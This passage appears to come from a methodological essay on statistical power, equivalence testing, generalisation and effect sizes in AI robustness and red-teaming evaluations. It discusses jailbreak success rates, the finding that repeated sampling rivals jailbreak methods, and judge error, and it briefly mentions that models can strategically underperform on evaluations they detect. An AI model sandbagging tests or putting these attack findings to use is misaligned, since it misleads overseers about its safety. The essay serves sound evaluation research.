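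The reasoning goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, whose version was stricter. *REACT to NHST* (2023) quotes a passage in which Neyman allows researchers to accept a null hypothesis only if the test had a large chance, "say .95 or greater", of detecting an appreciable error in it. An effect with 95% power lies 3.6 standard errors from zero, and the confidence interval around a nonsignificant result includes it only when p is between 0.05 and 0.10. So most of the problem comes from treating 80% power, a convention for planning studies, as a standard of proof.

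Even at Neyman's level, power is a crude measure because it ignores how far the result fell short of the cutoff. A contributor to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) compares it with Mayo's "severity", which replaces the cutoff with the observed result. Severity is the chance of a result at least as large as the one observed, if the true effect had some stated size. In the one-sided example with a mean of 1.4 and a standard error of 1, power reaches 95% at a true mean of 3.29, but severity reaches 95% at 3.04, which is also the upper 95% confidence bound. The bound from 95% power is therefore looser, while the bound from 80% power, 2.49, is too tight.

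Hoenig and Heisey also claim that the paradox itself carries over to detectable effects, but this claim is less convincing. Suppose both teams estimate a loss of two points, with standard errors of 1.1 for Team A and 2.0 for Team B. Team A has the smaller minimum detectable effect (3.1 points against 5.6), so someone reasoning from detectable effects would treat its result as the better evidence for no loss, although its p-value is 0.07 and Team B's is 0.32. But the 95% intervals are −0.2 to 4.2 for Team A and −1.9 to 5.9 for Team B, so Team A has better evidence both against a large loss and against a loss of exactly zero. The mistake is to treat these as one question, and to use Team A's minimum detectable effect of 3.1 points as the upper bound on its loss, which should be 4.2.

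A minimum detectable effect calculated after the fact does no harm if nobody uses it as a bound on the true effect. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), which tests whether a language model's scores for manuscripts match the outcomes of peer review, compared two ways of producing those scores on 100 papers. The observed gap in AUROC, a measure of how well scores separate better papers from worse ones, was 0.07, and the design had 80% power only for gaps of at least 0.10. The study reports that the comparison failed to meet its criterion but does not call the two methods equivalent.

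### Confidence intervals and equivalence tests

Hoenig and Heisey recommend reporting a confidence interval and argue that a power calculation then adds nothing. Values outside the interval are implausible, and the data cannot exclude any value inside it, even if the test had high power to detect that value.

Critics of power computed from the observed effect recommend an equivalence test for showing that an effect is negligible. The hypothesis to reject is then not that there is no effect, as in an ordinary test, but that the effect is at least as large as a margin Δ, which the researcher sets to the smallest effect that would matter. In the standard procedure, which Schuirmann published in 1987, the researcher checks whether a 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains that the interval is 90% rather than 95%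 because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. It also states that only an equivalence test, or an interval method that amounts to one, can support a claim that an effect is negligible.

Suppose a team wants to claim that its defence lowers accuracy by at most two points. It gives the same 2,000 ordinary questions to the model with and without the defence. The undefended model correctly answers 60 questions that the defended model gets wrong, and the defended model correctly answers 40 that the undefended model gets wrong. The estimated loss is 20 questions in 2,000, or 1.0 point, with a standard error of about √(60 + 40)/2,000 = 0.5 points. The 90% interval runs from 0.2 to 1.8 points, which is entirely below two, so the team can make its claim. (Strictly, the claim needs only the upper limit, because it doesn't restrict how much a defence may improve accuracy.)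 McNemar's test on the same data gives p ≈ 0.046, so the loss is statistically significant even though it is small enough to accept.

If the team had used only 500 questions, with the same proportions, the estimated loss would still be 1.0 point, but p would be 0.32 and the 90% interval would run from −0.6 to 2.6. The team could then truthfully report "no significant loss of accuracy", even though the defence might lower accuracy by more than two points.

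The power approach gets this backwards. Treated as a formal procedure, it accepts the team's claim if the loss is not significant and the test had at least 80% power to detect a loss of two points. The 2,000-question study had enough power, but its loss was significant, so it fails. The table shows how large an observed loss could be with the claim still accepted:

| Standard error | Power approach | Equivalence test |
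| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 points | 1.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 0.5 points | 1.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.2 points | 0.4 points | 1.7 points |

As measurements become more precise, even a trivial loss becomes significant, so the power approach requires a smaller and smaller observed loss. The equivalence test instead becomes easier to pass, as it should.

Power still matters when the team plans an equivalence test. If the two versions disagree on 5% of questions, as above, and the true loss is zero, the team needs about 770 questions for an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below two points. If the true loss is one point, it needs about 3,100.

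The choice of test also determines who bears the burden of proof. Hoenig and Heisey think researchers turned to post-hoc power because they kept testing a null hypothesis of no effect in fields such as product safety, where people want to avoid missing a harmful effect. Robustness evaluation often has the same problem. A developer who reports "no significant increase in attack success" after a model update benefits from a small, noisy evaluation. An equivalence test removes that advantage because a noisy evaluation produces a wide confidence interval and fails the test.

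### Schimmack's reply

Ulrich Schimmack accepts the derivation. Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* calls the central argument valid for a single test, and compares estimating a test's power from its own result to estimating a population's mean from one data point. But researchers routinely estimate means by averaging many data points, and Schimmack argues that they can also estimate power by averaging results across studies.

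The post gives a hypothetical example in which a researcher plans four studies of 128 people each, to have 80% power at d = 0.50. All four results are non-significant, with observed d values of 0, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.15. Their average is 0.15, which implies a power of about 13% per study, so four failures in a row would be unsurprising. Schimmack's standard error for the average is half what it should be (√(4/512) gives 0.088, not 0.044), but the conclusion still holds with the correct value. The 95% interval for d runs from about −0.02 to 0.32, so the power of each study was at most about 45%, well short of the planned 80%. A critic could rightly answer that the interval for d already excludes 0.50 and that converting it to power adds no information, but the conversion does explain why all four studies failed.

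Schimmack criticizes the methodologists Blakeley McShane and Ulf Böckenholt for planning from noisy estimates. They supplied the experiment with d = 0.43 and an implied power anywhere from 6% to 99%. They consider observed power too uncertain to be useful, but propose a method for planning the next study from a single earlier result. For this experiment, the method shrinks the estimate to about d = 0.36 and recommends 95 people per group for 80% power in a one-sided test. If the new study then found exactly d = 0.36, its 95% interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.65. According to Replication Index, the implied power in a two-sided test would be anywhere from 7% to 99%, almost as wide a range as before.

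The mathematics supports Schimmack here. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) derives the chance that a future study of size n* will miss an effect, given a first study of size n. With the observed z_p in place of the unknown true value, the power of the future study is

1 − Φ(z_α − z_p·√(n*/n))

If the new study is the same size as the original, the square root is 1 and the expression becomes Hoenig and Heisey's formula for observed power. A researcher who trusts this number when planning a replication therefore cannot consistently dismiss it as a description of the original study.

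Schimmack has also answered the objection that observed power is only a transformed p-value. Replication Index's *The Abuse of Effect Sizes* calls that objection one of the less convincing arguments, since many statistical quantities are transformations of each other. This is a fair reply to the claim that the calculation is meaningless, but it doesn't justify presenting observed power as further support for a significant result.

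Hoenig and Heisey considered putting a confidence interval around post-experiment power, as Schimmack recommends, and called the idea superfluous. They found it odd to insist on using power to interpret a test and then use a confidence interval to interpret the power. Their objection seems right for non-significant results, because a confidence interval for the effect is simpler and answers the question directly. Their paper hardly discusses very strong results, where even the lower limit implies high power.

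Some critics go further and deny that a completed study has a power that could be estimated. Replication Index's *The Schimmack-Pek Controversy* (2025) attributes to the psychologist Jolynn Pek the view that power applies only to the design phase. Schimmack replies that a lottery win remains improbable after it has happened, and that a study, whatever its outcome, likewise had some probability of reaching significance. That reply is sound, but it doesn't show that anyone can estimate the probability well. *Misplaced Confidence in Observed Power* extends its criticism to average power across studies, so the dispute about sets of studies is still open.

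Schimmack and the critics disagree much less about single studies. Both accept that the p-value determines observed power, and that observed power therefore cannot show whether a non-significant result is due to the absence of an effect or to a small sample. They also agree that true power depends on an unknown effect size and that researchers should report confidence intervals.

### Three recent uses

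Three papers from 2026 each had a non-significant result and a calculation suggesting that the study was too small, but they drew different conclusions. Only one is a robustness study, on training vision models against difficult scenes. The other two concern fabricated citations and gender bias in student essays.

*Contaminated Collaboration* compared how often students used "agentic" language, which describes people as independent and ambitious, in essays about men and about women. Among students with a neutral AI assistant, the gap was 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 (d = 0.22, p = 0.49). The study could reliably detect only effects of d = 0.875 or more, and the paper concludes that the null result reflects "insufficient power" rather than "absent bias". The calculation shows that the study could have missed a bias, but not that a bias existed. The paper's 95% interval for the gap runs from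 −0.054 to 0.122, so the data are compatible with no gap, a small gap in the opposite direction, and the 0.117 gap among students who had no AI assistant.

Elsewhere, the same paper treats a null result as proof of no effect. Students recommended a gender-stereotyped occupation in 18 of 40 essays without AI and in 16 of 41 with the neutral assistant (p = 0.656), which the paper says confirms "baseline equivalence". The difference is six percentage points, but its 90% interval runs from about −12 to 24 points, so an equivalence test with any reasonable margin would fail. This sample was too small to show whether there was an effect, as was the sample behind the null result that the paper treats as a hidden effect.

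Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, was more careful. Naboulsi gave 900 questions to twelve checkpoints, which are versions of language models saved at different stages of training. Before collecting data, Naboulsi registered the prediction that later training stages would increase fabrication most on questions whose real sources are obscure. Fabrication rose steeply with training, but the predicted extra rise was not significant. The odds of fabrication grew about 9% faster per stage on obscure questions than on well-known ones, with a 95% interval from 2% slower to 21% faster.

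The registered plan assumed 23 checkpoints, but the study used twelve. Naboulsi recalculated power for twelve, keeping the plan's effect size, and it fell from 97.5% to 73%, or to 54% at the strictest threshold that the correction for multiple tests could impose. Naboulsi writes that low power "is not evidence for the effect", keeps the verdict "not supported", and rejects power at the observed estimate as circular. Naboulsi then added three checkpoints under a rule fixed before they produced any data, which raised power to 83% (69% at the strictest threshold). The estimate changed sign, with an interval from 14% slower to 1% faster per stage. Naboulsi calls this interval "the more useful number", as Hoenig and Heisey would. By their standard, though, Naboulsi was too quick to call the twelve-checkpoint result uninformative, since its interval already excluded an extra rise of more than 21%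 per stage.

After a non-significant result, Nugent and Deng collected more data and used a power calculation to explain why their first test might have missed the difference. One of their four tasks was to estimate which way a surface faces at each pixel of an image. With five training seeds per method, their adversarial training had the lowest average worst-case error, 27 degrees, against 37 to 51 for the four alternatives. Three of the four comparisons were not significant, with p-values from 0.056 to 0.15. One of the five adversarial training seeds had a worst-case error of 44 degrees, while the other four were between 19 and 28.

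To estimate power, they divided each method's five results by their geometric mean, which left only the variation between seeds. They then drew random samples from these values, multiplied the alternative method's values by 1.5 to create a known difference, and ran the Mann-Whitney test. Over 4,000 simulated experiments, averaged across the four alternatives, the test detected the difference 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen.

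This is close to observed power, because the variation came from the same five seeds and the assumed ratio of 1.5 falls within the range of ratios they had produced (about 1.4 to 1.9). The 33% therefore couldn't establish whether the method worked, and Nugent and Deng say only that low power "may explain" the null result. In their fifteen-seed replication, the method beat every alternative with p-values of at most about 0.002. Card and colleagues warn that anyone who keeps collecting data until a result is significant will eventually get one, so a second attempt after a failed test deserves some suspicion. But these results would still be significant if the threshold were halved to 0.025 to allow for two attempts. The ratios also barely changed, from 1.63 to 1.62 against standard training and from 1.40 to 1.35 against the best alternative. Two of the fifteen new runs also had worst-case errors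 above 40 degrees, so the bad seed was not a fluke.

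## The case that generalisation, not sample size, is the main limit

Power is about repeating a study with the same model, attack, judge and kind of prompts, but most robustness claims are about other models, attacks, tasks or users. A third view of small robustness studies is that uncertainty about these claims is usually much larger than sampling error, so it matters little whether the original study had 73% power or 99%.

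A large effect on one model doesn't show that the effect generalises. Suppose a filter cuts attack success on one chatbot by 60 percentage points. It might do the same on every other chatbot, or it might do nothing on them. The data from the tested chatbot would look the same either way, so even a result with z = 6 can't distinguish between these possibilities. To generalise, the team has to assume that the effect is consistent across chatbots.

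### Test inputs and deployment inputs

Let f(x) be the probability that a system fails on input x. Call the distribution of inputs in the test Q, and the distribution of inputs in real use P. There are then two failure rates:

R_Q = the average of f(x) over inputs drawn from Q

R_P = the average of f(x) over inputs drawn from P

A test estimates R_Q. More prompts from Q make that estimate more precise but provide no information about f on inputs that Q never produces.

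Suppose there are two kinds of attack on a chatbot. In region A, the attacker makes a harmful request in a single message. In region B, the attacker spreads the request over several messages. The team draws all its test prompts from region A and finds a failure rate of 1%. In real use, 10% of attacks come from region B, so

R_P = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × f_B

where f_B is the failure rate in region B. Nobody has measured f_B, so R_P could be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%. Another million prompts from region A would leave that range almost unchanged.

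The range widens if attackers react to the defence. Once they notice that region B works better, they can move there entirely, and R_P becomes f_B, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. This is less of a problem for ordinary accuracy tests, because people don't start photographing different plants when an identification app gets good at ferns.

A bound on R_P therefore needs an assumption that links the two distributions, such as that they are similar. Because f(x) lies between 0 and 1, R_P can exceed R_Q by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs. In the example the distance is 0.1, so R_P is at most 11%. If all attackers move to region B, the distance is 1 and the bound is useless.

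A team could also assume that the test covers every kind of input at least thinly. If no kind of input is more than w times as common in P as in Q, then R_P is at most w × R_Q. Suppose the team had taken 100 of its 10,000 prompts from region B, and the system had failed on 1% of prompts in A and 60% in B. The overall test failure rate would be about 1.6%, so with w = 10, the bound on R_P would be 16%. By reporting the regions separately, the team could calculate R_P instead of only bounding it. R_P would be 6.9% under the assumed mix and 60% if every attacker used region B. In this example, the team learns more about R_P from 100 prompts in B than from thousands in A.

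The remaining option is to argue from how the defence works. If a developer removed dangerous knowledge from a model, for example, it might not matter how an attacker phrases the request. For some image classifiers, researchers can prove that no permitted change to a given picture alters its label. The proof covers attacks nobody has tried, but only those within its threat model.

All of this also assumes that f is the same in the test and in use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* notes that models can strategically underperform on evaluations they detect. The paper lists three requirements for inferring behaviour in deployment from a test, and power concerns only the first, which is that the test has enough data. The other two are that its inputs represent those in deployment and that passing it reflects a real safety property rather than the model having learned to pass.

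Results may often carry over even when nothing guarantees that they will. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, a 1999 comparison of laboratory and field research on 38 topics found a lot of agreement, though the psychologist Greg Mitchell later re-examined the question with a larger sample. Whether a particular robustness result carries over is also an empirical question, and a power calculation doesn't help answer it.

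### Fixed and random factors

Statisticians normally handle variation between settings by classifying each thing that varies within a study, such as the model, the prompt template or the judge, as a fixed or random factor. A factor is fixed if the claim concerns only the examples of it in the study, and random if those examples represent a larger population that the claim also covers.

The psychologist Herbert Clark pointed out the difference in 1973, in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Suppose 50 people read twenty nouns and twenty verbs, and read the nouns faster on average. A test that treats only the people as a sample can show that other people would probably read these nouns faster too, but not that people read nouns in general faster than verbs, because a few difficult verbs could account for the whole gap.

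In *The generalizability crisis*, Tal Yarkoni extends the criticism. Psychologists routinely treat their subjects as a random factor, but few do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly intend to generalise over them. Yarkoni argues that this can greatly inflate false-positive rates. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* makes the same point about brain imaging. Most researchers would distrust a comparison of five highly variable people with five others, yet many routinely compare equally small sets of stimuli. The article recommends using more stimuli.

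The inflation can be severe in robustness work. Suppose a team compares two styles of jailbreak, role-play and fake emergencies. It writes five templates in each style and combines each template with 200 harmful requests. In truth both styles succeed 50% of the time on average, but individual templates vary around that average with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the team treats its results as 1,000 independent responses per style, it calculates a standard error of 2.2 points for the difference and calls any gap above 4.4 points significant. But the choice of templates adds far more noise than that, and the real standard error is about 9.7 points:

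√(2 × (15²/5 + 2,275/1,000)) ≈ 9.7

The 2,275 is the average variance of a single yes/no result, in squared percentage points. The team would find a significant difference about 65% of the time, even though neither style is better.

Whether a factor is fixed or random depends on the claim. The linguistics text *Statistical inferences* distinguishes narrow inference, which is about the groups in the study, from broad inference, which extends to unobserved groups. Linguists usually want to generalise across speakers, but they may care only about the particular word categories they studied. A company choosing a filter for the one chatbot it sells can treat the model as fixed, but a researcher claiming that a filter protects "language models" cannot. Yarkoni objects to studies that draw broad conclusions from statistics that support only narrow ones. Authors can always fix this by narrowing the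 conclusion, though the paper loses some of its appeal.

### Four models with 1,000 prompts each

Suppose a team tests k settings with n prompts in each. The true success rate varies between settings with variance σ²_between, and individual results vary within a setting with variance σ²_within. If the settings are a random sample and the prompts are independent (prompts in one test set are often correlated, which makes matters worse), the average over all settings has variance

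σ²_between/k + σ²_within/(kn)

Adding prompts to each setting reduces only the second term, so the team has to add settings to reduce the first. With only one setting (k = 1), as in many small studies, the team can't estimate the first term from its data.

Suppose a team tries a jailbreak on four models, with 1,000 prompts each, and finds success rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. If the team pools all 4,000 results as one sample, the average is 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/4,000), or 0.79 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 50% ± 1.55 percentage points.

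If the team instead treats the four models as a sample of models, the data are four numbers, one per model. Their standard deviation is 25.8 points, so their mean has a standard error of 25.8/√4 = 12.9 points. Four values give only a rough estimate of the spread across models, so the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 3.18, from the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, instead of 1.96. The interval is 50% ± 41 points.

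The prediction for a fifth model is wider still, because the new model will differ from the average as well. Its standard error is 25.8 × √(1 + 1/4) = 28.9 points, which gives 50% ± 92 points and covers every possible rate. (Working in log-odds keeps the limits between 0 and 100%. The interval for a typical model is then about 13% to 87%, and for a fifth model 1.5% to 98.5%.)

The table shows how the interval for the average would change under other designs if the spread between models stayed the same. The two terms are in squared percentage points.

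| Design | Total prompts | Between-model term | Within-model term | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 models, 10 prompts each | 40 | 166 | 50 | ± 47 points |
| 4 models, 1,000 prompts each | 4,000 | 166 | 0.5 | ± 41 points |
| 4 models, 100,000 prompts each | 400,000 | 166 | 0.005 | ± 41 points |
| 20 models, 10 prompts each | 200 | 33 | 10 | ± 14 points |
| 20 models, 200 prompts each | 4,000 | 33 | 0.5 | ± 12 points |

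Two hundred prompts spread over twenty models are worth more, for this purpose, than 400,000 prompts on four.

The ±41 depends on the assumption that the four models are a random sample from some population of models, which is almost never true in practice. Teams pick models that are popular, cheap or easy to access. Four models derived from the same base model might give similar results and produce an interval that is too narrow. A sample taken today also can't include next year's models, which developers may have trained against the attack being tested. The wide interval is therefore not a trustworthy forecast either, but the pooled interval is worse as a statement about models in general because it in effect assumes that models don't differ.

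Whether generalisation is the main limit depends on how much settings differ. The between-model term is larger once n exceeds σ²_within/σ²_between, which happens after three prompts per model in the four-model example. If the models' true rates instead had a standard deviation of 2 points around 50%, it would take more than 600 prompts per model, and a team with 50 prompts would be right to worry about sample size first. Published results, such as the 84-point spread in leak rates among the fifteen computer-use agents, suggest that large differences are common.

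Small studies can sometimes support broader claims, however. A claim about a defence depends on how much its *effect* varies between models, and the effect may be far more stable than the success rates. Suppose a filter lowers the four rates from 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% to 10%, 28%, 46% and 70%. The reductions are 10, 12, 14 and 10 points. Treating the models as a random sample now gives an average reduction of 11.5 ± 3 points. A team that reports the effect separately for each model can therefore make a modest broad claim from a few models, provided that the effects agree and the models are not close relatives. Testing only one model gives no evidence of such agreement, however large the effect.

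### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

The same choice arises with the questions in a test. NIST's *New Report* (2026), an overview of the agency's publication AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in a benchmark) from generalised accuracy (performance across the wider set of similar questions). Evaluators often report one number without saying which they mean.

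Suppose a model answers a 200-question benchmark many times, and always gets the same 140 right and the other 60 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is 70%, with no uncertainty. Its generalised accuracy is uncertain, because a different 200 questions might have been easier or harder. If the questions are a random sample, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/200) = 3.2 points, and the 95% interval is 70% ± 6.4 points. The same applies to attack success rates. A company can check whether an update fixed 200 known jailbreaks using only the success rate on those 200, but it needs the wider interval to draw conclusions about jailbreaks of the same general kind.

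The usual formula, the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, gives a valid interval for generalised accuracy but an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy. NIST applied both measures to GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and noted that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Likewise, evidence could strongly support the claim that "Model X is safer than model Y" for one set of prompts but not for prompts in general.

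NIST also recommends generalised linear mixed models, a type of statistical model that can separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next. An evaluator with money for more tests should therefore lean towards writing new questions for the table task and rerunning existing ones for the logic task.

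Generalised accuracy extends a result only to similar questions, not to a new attack. Even this assumes that the benchmark resembles a random sample. Fodor doubts that assumption in *Line Goes Up?* (2025) because language models' results on different prompts from one benchmark are often highly correlated. This is partly because the prompts are similar in meaning.

### Claims that need no generalisation

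Many robustness papers claim only that an attack is possible. One reproducible success is enough to support that claim, regardless of the sample size or the choice of models. If a researcher gets a chatbot to write working malware once, the chatbot can write malware, even if the next 99 attempts fail.

Critics often complain that laboratory experiments use unrepresentative people in artificial conditions. The psychologist Douglas Mook replies in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) that many experimenters never meant to generalise to the outside world. Some want to test a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, and others want to show what can occur, "even if it rarely does".

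Early work on adversarial examples fits this description well. Goodfellow and colleagues used their one-step attack to test their explanation for why tiny changes fool a classifier, and the explanation passed. The test doesn't depend on whether real attackers would alter pictures of handwritten digits.

Mook adds that when researchers do generalise, an artificial setting can make the finding stronger. An attack that succeeds with black-box access and ten tries must also be available to an attacker with white-box access and a thousand tries, who can do the same thing. This generalisation follows logically, so it doesn't require a sample of attackers.

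A defence paper usually claims that attacks within a threat model will fail, including attacks that nobody has tried. One successful attack refutes this claim, but no number of failed attacks proves it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* expresses this difference as a change in the odds that a model can produce some harmful output under any method of attack. If the test procedure has a probability ε of wrongly reporting such an output, a reproduced finding multiplies those odds by 1/ε, which is 50 when ε is 2%. When the output is rare, a test that finds nothing barely changes the odds, because a model that can produce the output would probably have passed too.

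An attack paper therefore shouldn't need a random sample of models, and a defence paper shouldn't be accepted merely for meeting the standard for an attack paper. But the claim that an attack can succeed is weak, and it has become less interesting now that jailbreaks are familiar and few people doubt that someone can break a given chatbot with enough effort. People want to know how much effort an attack takes, how often it works and whether it beats older attacks. Answering those questions requires rates and fair comparisons.

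### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, can provide an "existence proof" without measuring anything. They object to how researchers use attack success rates. A claim that one attack is better than another compares the underlying success probabilities, which statisticians call estimands, and not just the observed rates. They consider the comparison meaningful when it makes sense to compare the two estimands (conceptual coherence) and the observed rates measure them properly (measurement validity).

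Conceptual coherence is easy to violate. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published jailbreak study whose comparison was much like setting two-year survival on a new drug against three-year survival on the old one, which no medical journal would accept. The study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an established one, GCG, against the same version of the Llama 2 chatbot. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt, and the researchers generated a single response with the final string. For their own attack, they generated eight responses under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words, and a scoring model then chose the most promising of the 392. With that many independent tries, even a 1% chance per try gives at least one success 98% of the time. The 58-point gap counts as "very large" (h ≈ 1.28), but it can't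 show which attack is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own experiment to see how much the extra tries mattered. They generated 49 responses to each of the study's 100 harmful prompts under each of the 49 settings. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's word choices are). The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, because higher temperatures spread the chances of success more evenly over the prompts. As a simplified example, if half the prompts succeed 40% of the time and the rest never do, the average is 20% and about half the prompts succeed at least once in 49 tries. If every prompt succeeds 20% of the time, the average is the same, but almost all of them succeed at least once.

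This makes simply repeating a prompt a strong alternative to jailbreak methods. Another published comparison tested 17 such methods with about 50 tries each. Against a small Llama 2 model, the best had a success rate of 88%, and most were below 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the harmful prompts to the same model unaltered, 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. They used a different judge, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the result casts doubt on how much the jailbreak methods add.

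Measurement validity can fail because of the prompts. The same 17-method comparison used 160 supposedly harmful prompts, and the models complied with 31% to 52% of them even with no attack. Some were harmless, such as a question about how adult websites' subscriptions work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that compliance would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence about safety.

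Judges cause a subtler problem. If α is the true success probability, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In one of the paper's examples, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. But it makes different mistakes on the two. On system A it recognises 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures, which gives a measured rate of 46%. On system B the figures are 90% and 30%, and the measured rate is 60%.

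With 1,000 prompts per system, that 14-point gap would typically produce z ≈ 6.3. Schimmack's cautious calculation, which uses the lower confidence limit, would then give a power of about 99%. An exact repeat with the same judge would almost certainly find the gap again, even though the two systems are equally safe. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack.

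## Whether a large effect belongs to the system or to the measurement

Cohen's d is a difference divided by a standard deviation, so it can be large because the difference is large or because the standard deviation is tiny, as it often is in machine learning.

### Large values of d from small changes

Suppose researchers train an image classifier five times with an old method and five times with a new one. Within each group they change only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. Accuracy under attack averages 50.0% with the old method and 50.6% with the new one, a gain of only six images in every thousand. The standard deviation between seeds is 0.2 points, so d = 0.6/0.2 = 3, well past Sawilowsky's threshold for "huge". Observed power is Φ(3·√(5/2) − 1.96), or about 99.7%.

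The arithmetic is correct, and the researchers can be confident that the new method does better on this test set. But d compares the improvement with the variation between seeds, which doesn't matter to an attacker. If the researchers instead treat each image as an observation, the standard deviation is about 50 points, because every answer is either right or wrong, and d falls to 0.012.

When each observation is itself an average, d also depends on how much data went into the average. Take two chatbots with true attack success rates of 50% and 55%. If each observation is the success rate in a run of 100 fresh prompts, the standard deviation across runs is about 5 points and d is about 1. With 10,000 prompts per run, the standard deviation falls to about 0.5 points and d rises to about 10. Effect sizes are independent of sample size only while the unit of observation stays the same. A paper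 that reports d should therefore specify which standard deviation it used and also give the raw difference.

### Percentage points, ratios and Cohen's h

Cohen's h doesn't require choosing a standard deviation, but its value depends on where the two rates lie between 0 and 100%. The table compares it with the risk ratio (one rate divided by the other) and the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a rate p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

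| Attack success rates | Difference | Risk ratio | h | Difference in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% and 1% | 0.9 points | 10 | 0.14 | 2.31 |
| 1% and 6% | 5 points | 6 | 0.29 | 1.84 |
| 50% and 55% | 5 points | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 94% and 99% | 5 points | 1.05 | 0.29 | 1.84 |

Cohen's h for a five-point difference is almost three times as large near either end of the scale as in the middle. But a tenfold increase from 0.1% to 1% is still below Cohen's threshold for a "small" effect.

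A risk ratio depends on which outcome the researchers count. In the last row, the ratio is 1.05 for successful attacks but 6 for failed attacks, whose rates are 6% and 1%. Ackerman and colleagues object to a similar measure, the performance drop rate, which expresses a change as a fraction of the starting score. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as an 87.5% drop, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as a drop of −700%. For a rise from zero, the rate is undefined. With h, the two changes between 0.8 and 0.1 have the same size, 1.57.

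The choice of scale can reverse a conclusion. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) gave twelve language models 400 harmful requests in plain form and then inside published jailbreak templates. The templates raised the success rate from 11.8% to 70.8% on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and from 1.8% to 12.6% on the largest. The smaller model had the larger increase in percentage points (59.0 against 10.8), but the larger model had the larger ratio (7.0 against 6.0). Pal prefers log-odds because a ratio has a ceiling that depends on the starting rate. A rate of 11.8% can rise at most 8.5-fold, while a rate of 1.8% can rise 56-fold. Across all twelve models, the increase ranged from 7.6 to 59.0 percentage points but only from 1.7 to 2.9 in log-odds, which suggests that the templates weaken small and large models by roughly similar amounts. For a company choosing a model, it should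 still matter more that one of them complied with 71% of the requests.

A study should always report both rates, and the best way to summarize the difference between them depends on the question. Percentage points are best for estimating how many more attacks will succeed. Ratios are more useful when failures are rare and attackers keep trying. Cutting a rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the average number of independent tries needed for a success from 100 to 1,000, whereas cutting it from 55% to 50% raises that number from 1.8 to 2. Log-odds help compare the same change across models with different starting rates. Cohen's h is mainly useful for working out sample sizes.

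### Exaggeration in significant results

Small studies tend to overstate effects when only their significant results get attention. If a filter cuts an attack's true success rate from 20% to 10%, a study with 50 prompts per arm has about 29% power to detect the drop, and the observed difference must be at least 14 points to be significant. Every significant result in the right direction therefore overstates the true 10-point effect, and their average drop is about 18 points.

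Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the factor by which significant results overstate an effect the exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error. The ratio here is 1.8. For normally distributed estimates, it is 1.12 at 80% power, about 1.4 at 50% and about 2.5 at 17%. They also define a Type S (sign) error, in which a significant result points in the wrong direction. Type S errors become a serious risk only when power is below about 10%.

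One of their examples is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and the others 48% (p = 0.015). Earlier research had rarely found sex-ratio differences of more than one or two percentage points. If the true difference were one percentage point, a statistically significant result from this survey would overstate it eightfold on average and would have a 19% chance of having the wrong sign.

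Observed power hides the problem because it is calculated from the exaggerated effect. In the filter example, an average significant result has z ≈ 2.6, which gives an observed power of about 74% although the true power is 29%. Gelman and Carlin share Hoenig and Heisey's objections to this calculation but still recommend analysing a design after collecting the data, using an effect size from outside the study, particularly when the result looks strong.

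Card and colleagues brought the idea to language processing in 2020. In their example, a new model is truly two points more accurate than the old one, and the two models agree on 90% of items. A test set of 500 items has 25% power, and significant results overstate the gain by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 items, power is nearly 80% and the factor is 1.1. They found that some popular test sets of the time were too small to reliably detect the gains researchers claimed on them. SST-2, with 1,821 sentences, could reliably detect a gain of about 1.0 points, but the average claimed gain was 0.57.

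Selection for significance inflates results as strong as z = 6 only slightly. If the true effect were at the lower confidence limit, about 4 standard errors from zero, significant results would exaggerate it by about 1% on average. Results with a large h, few trials and a p-value just below 0.05 deserve distrust.

### The best and worst of many systems

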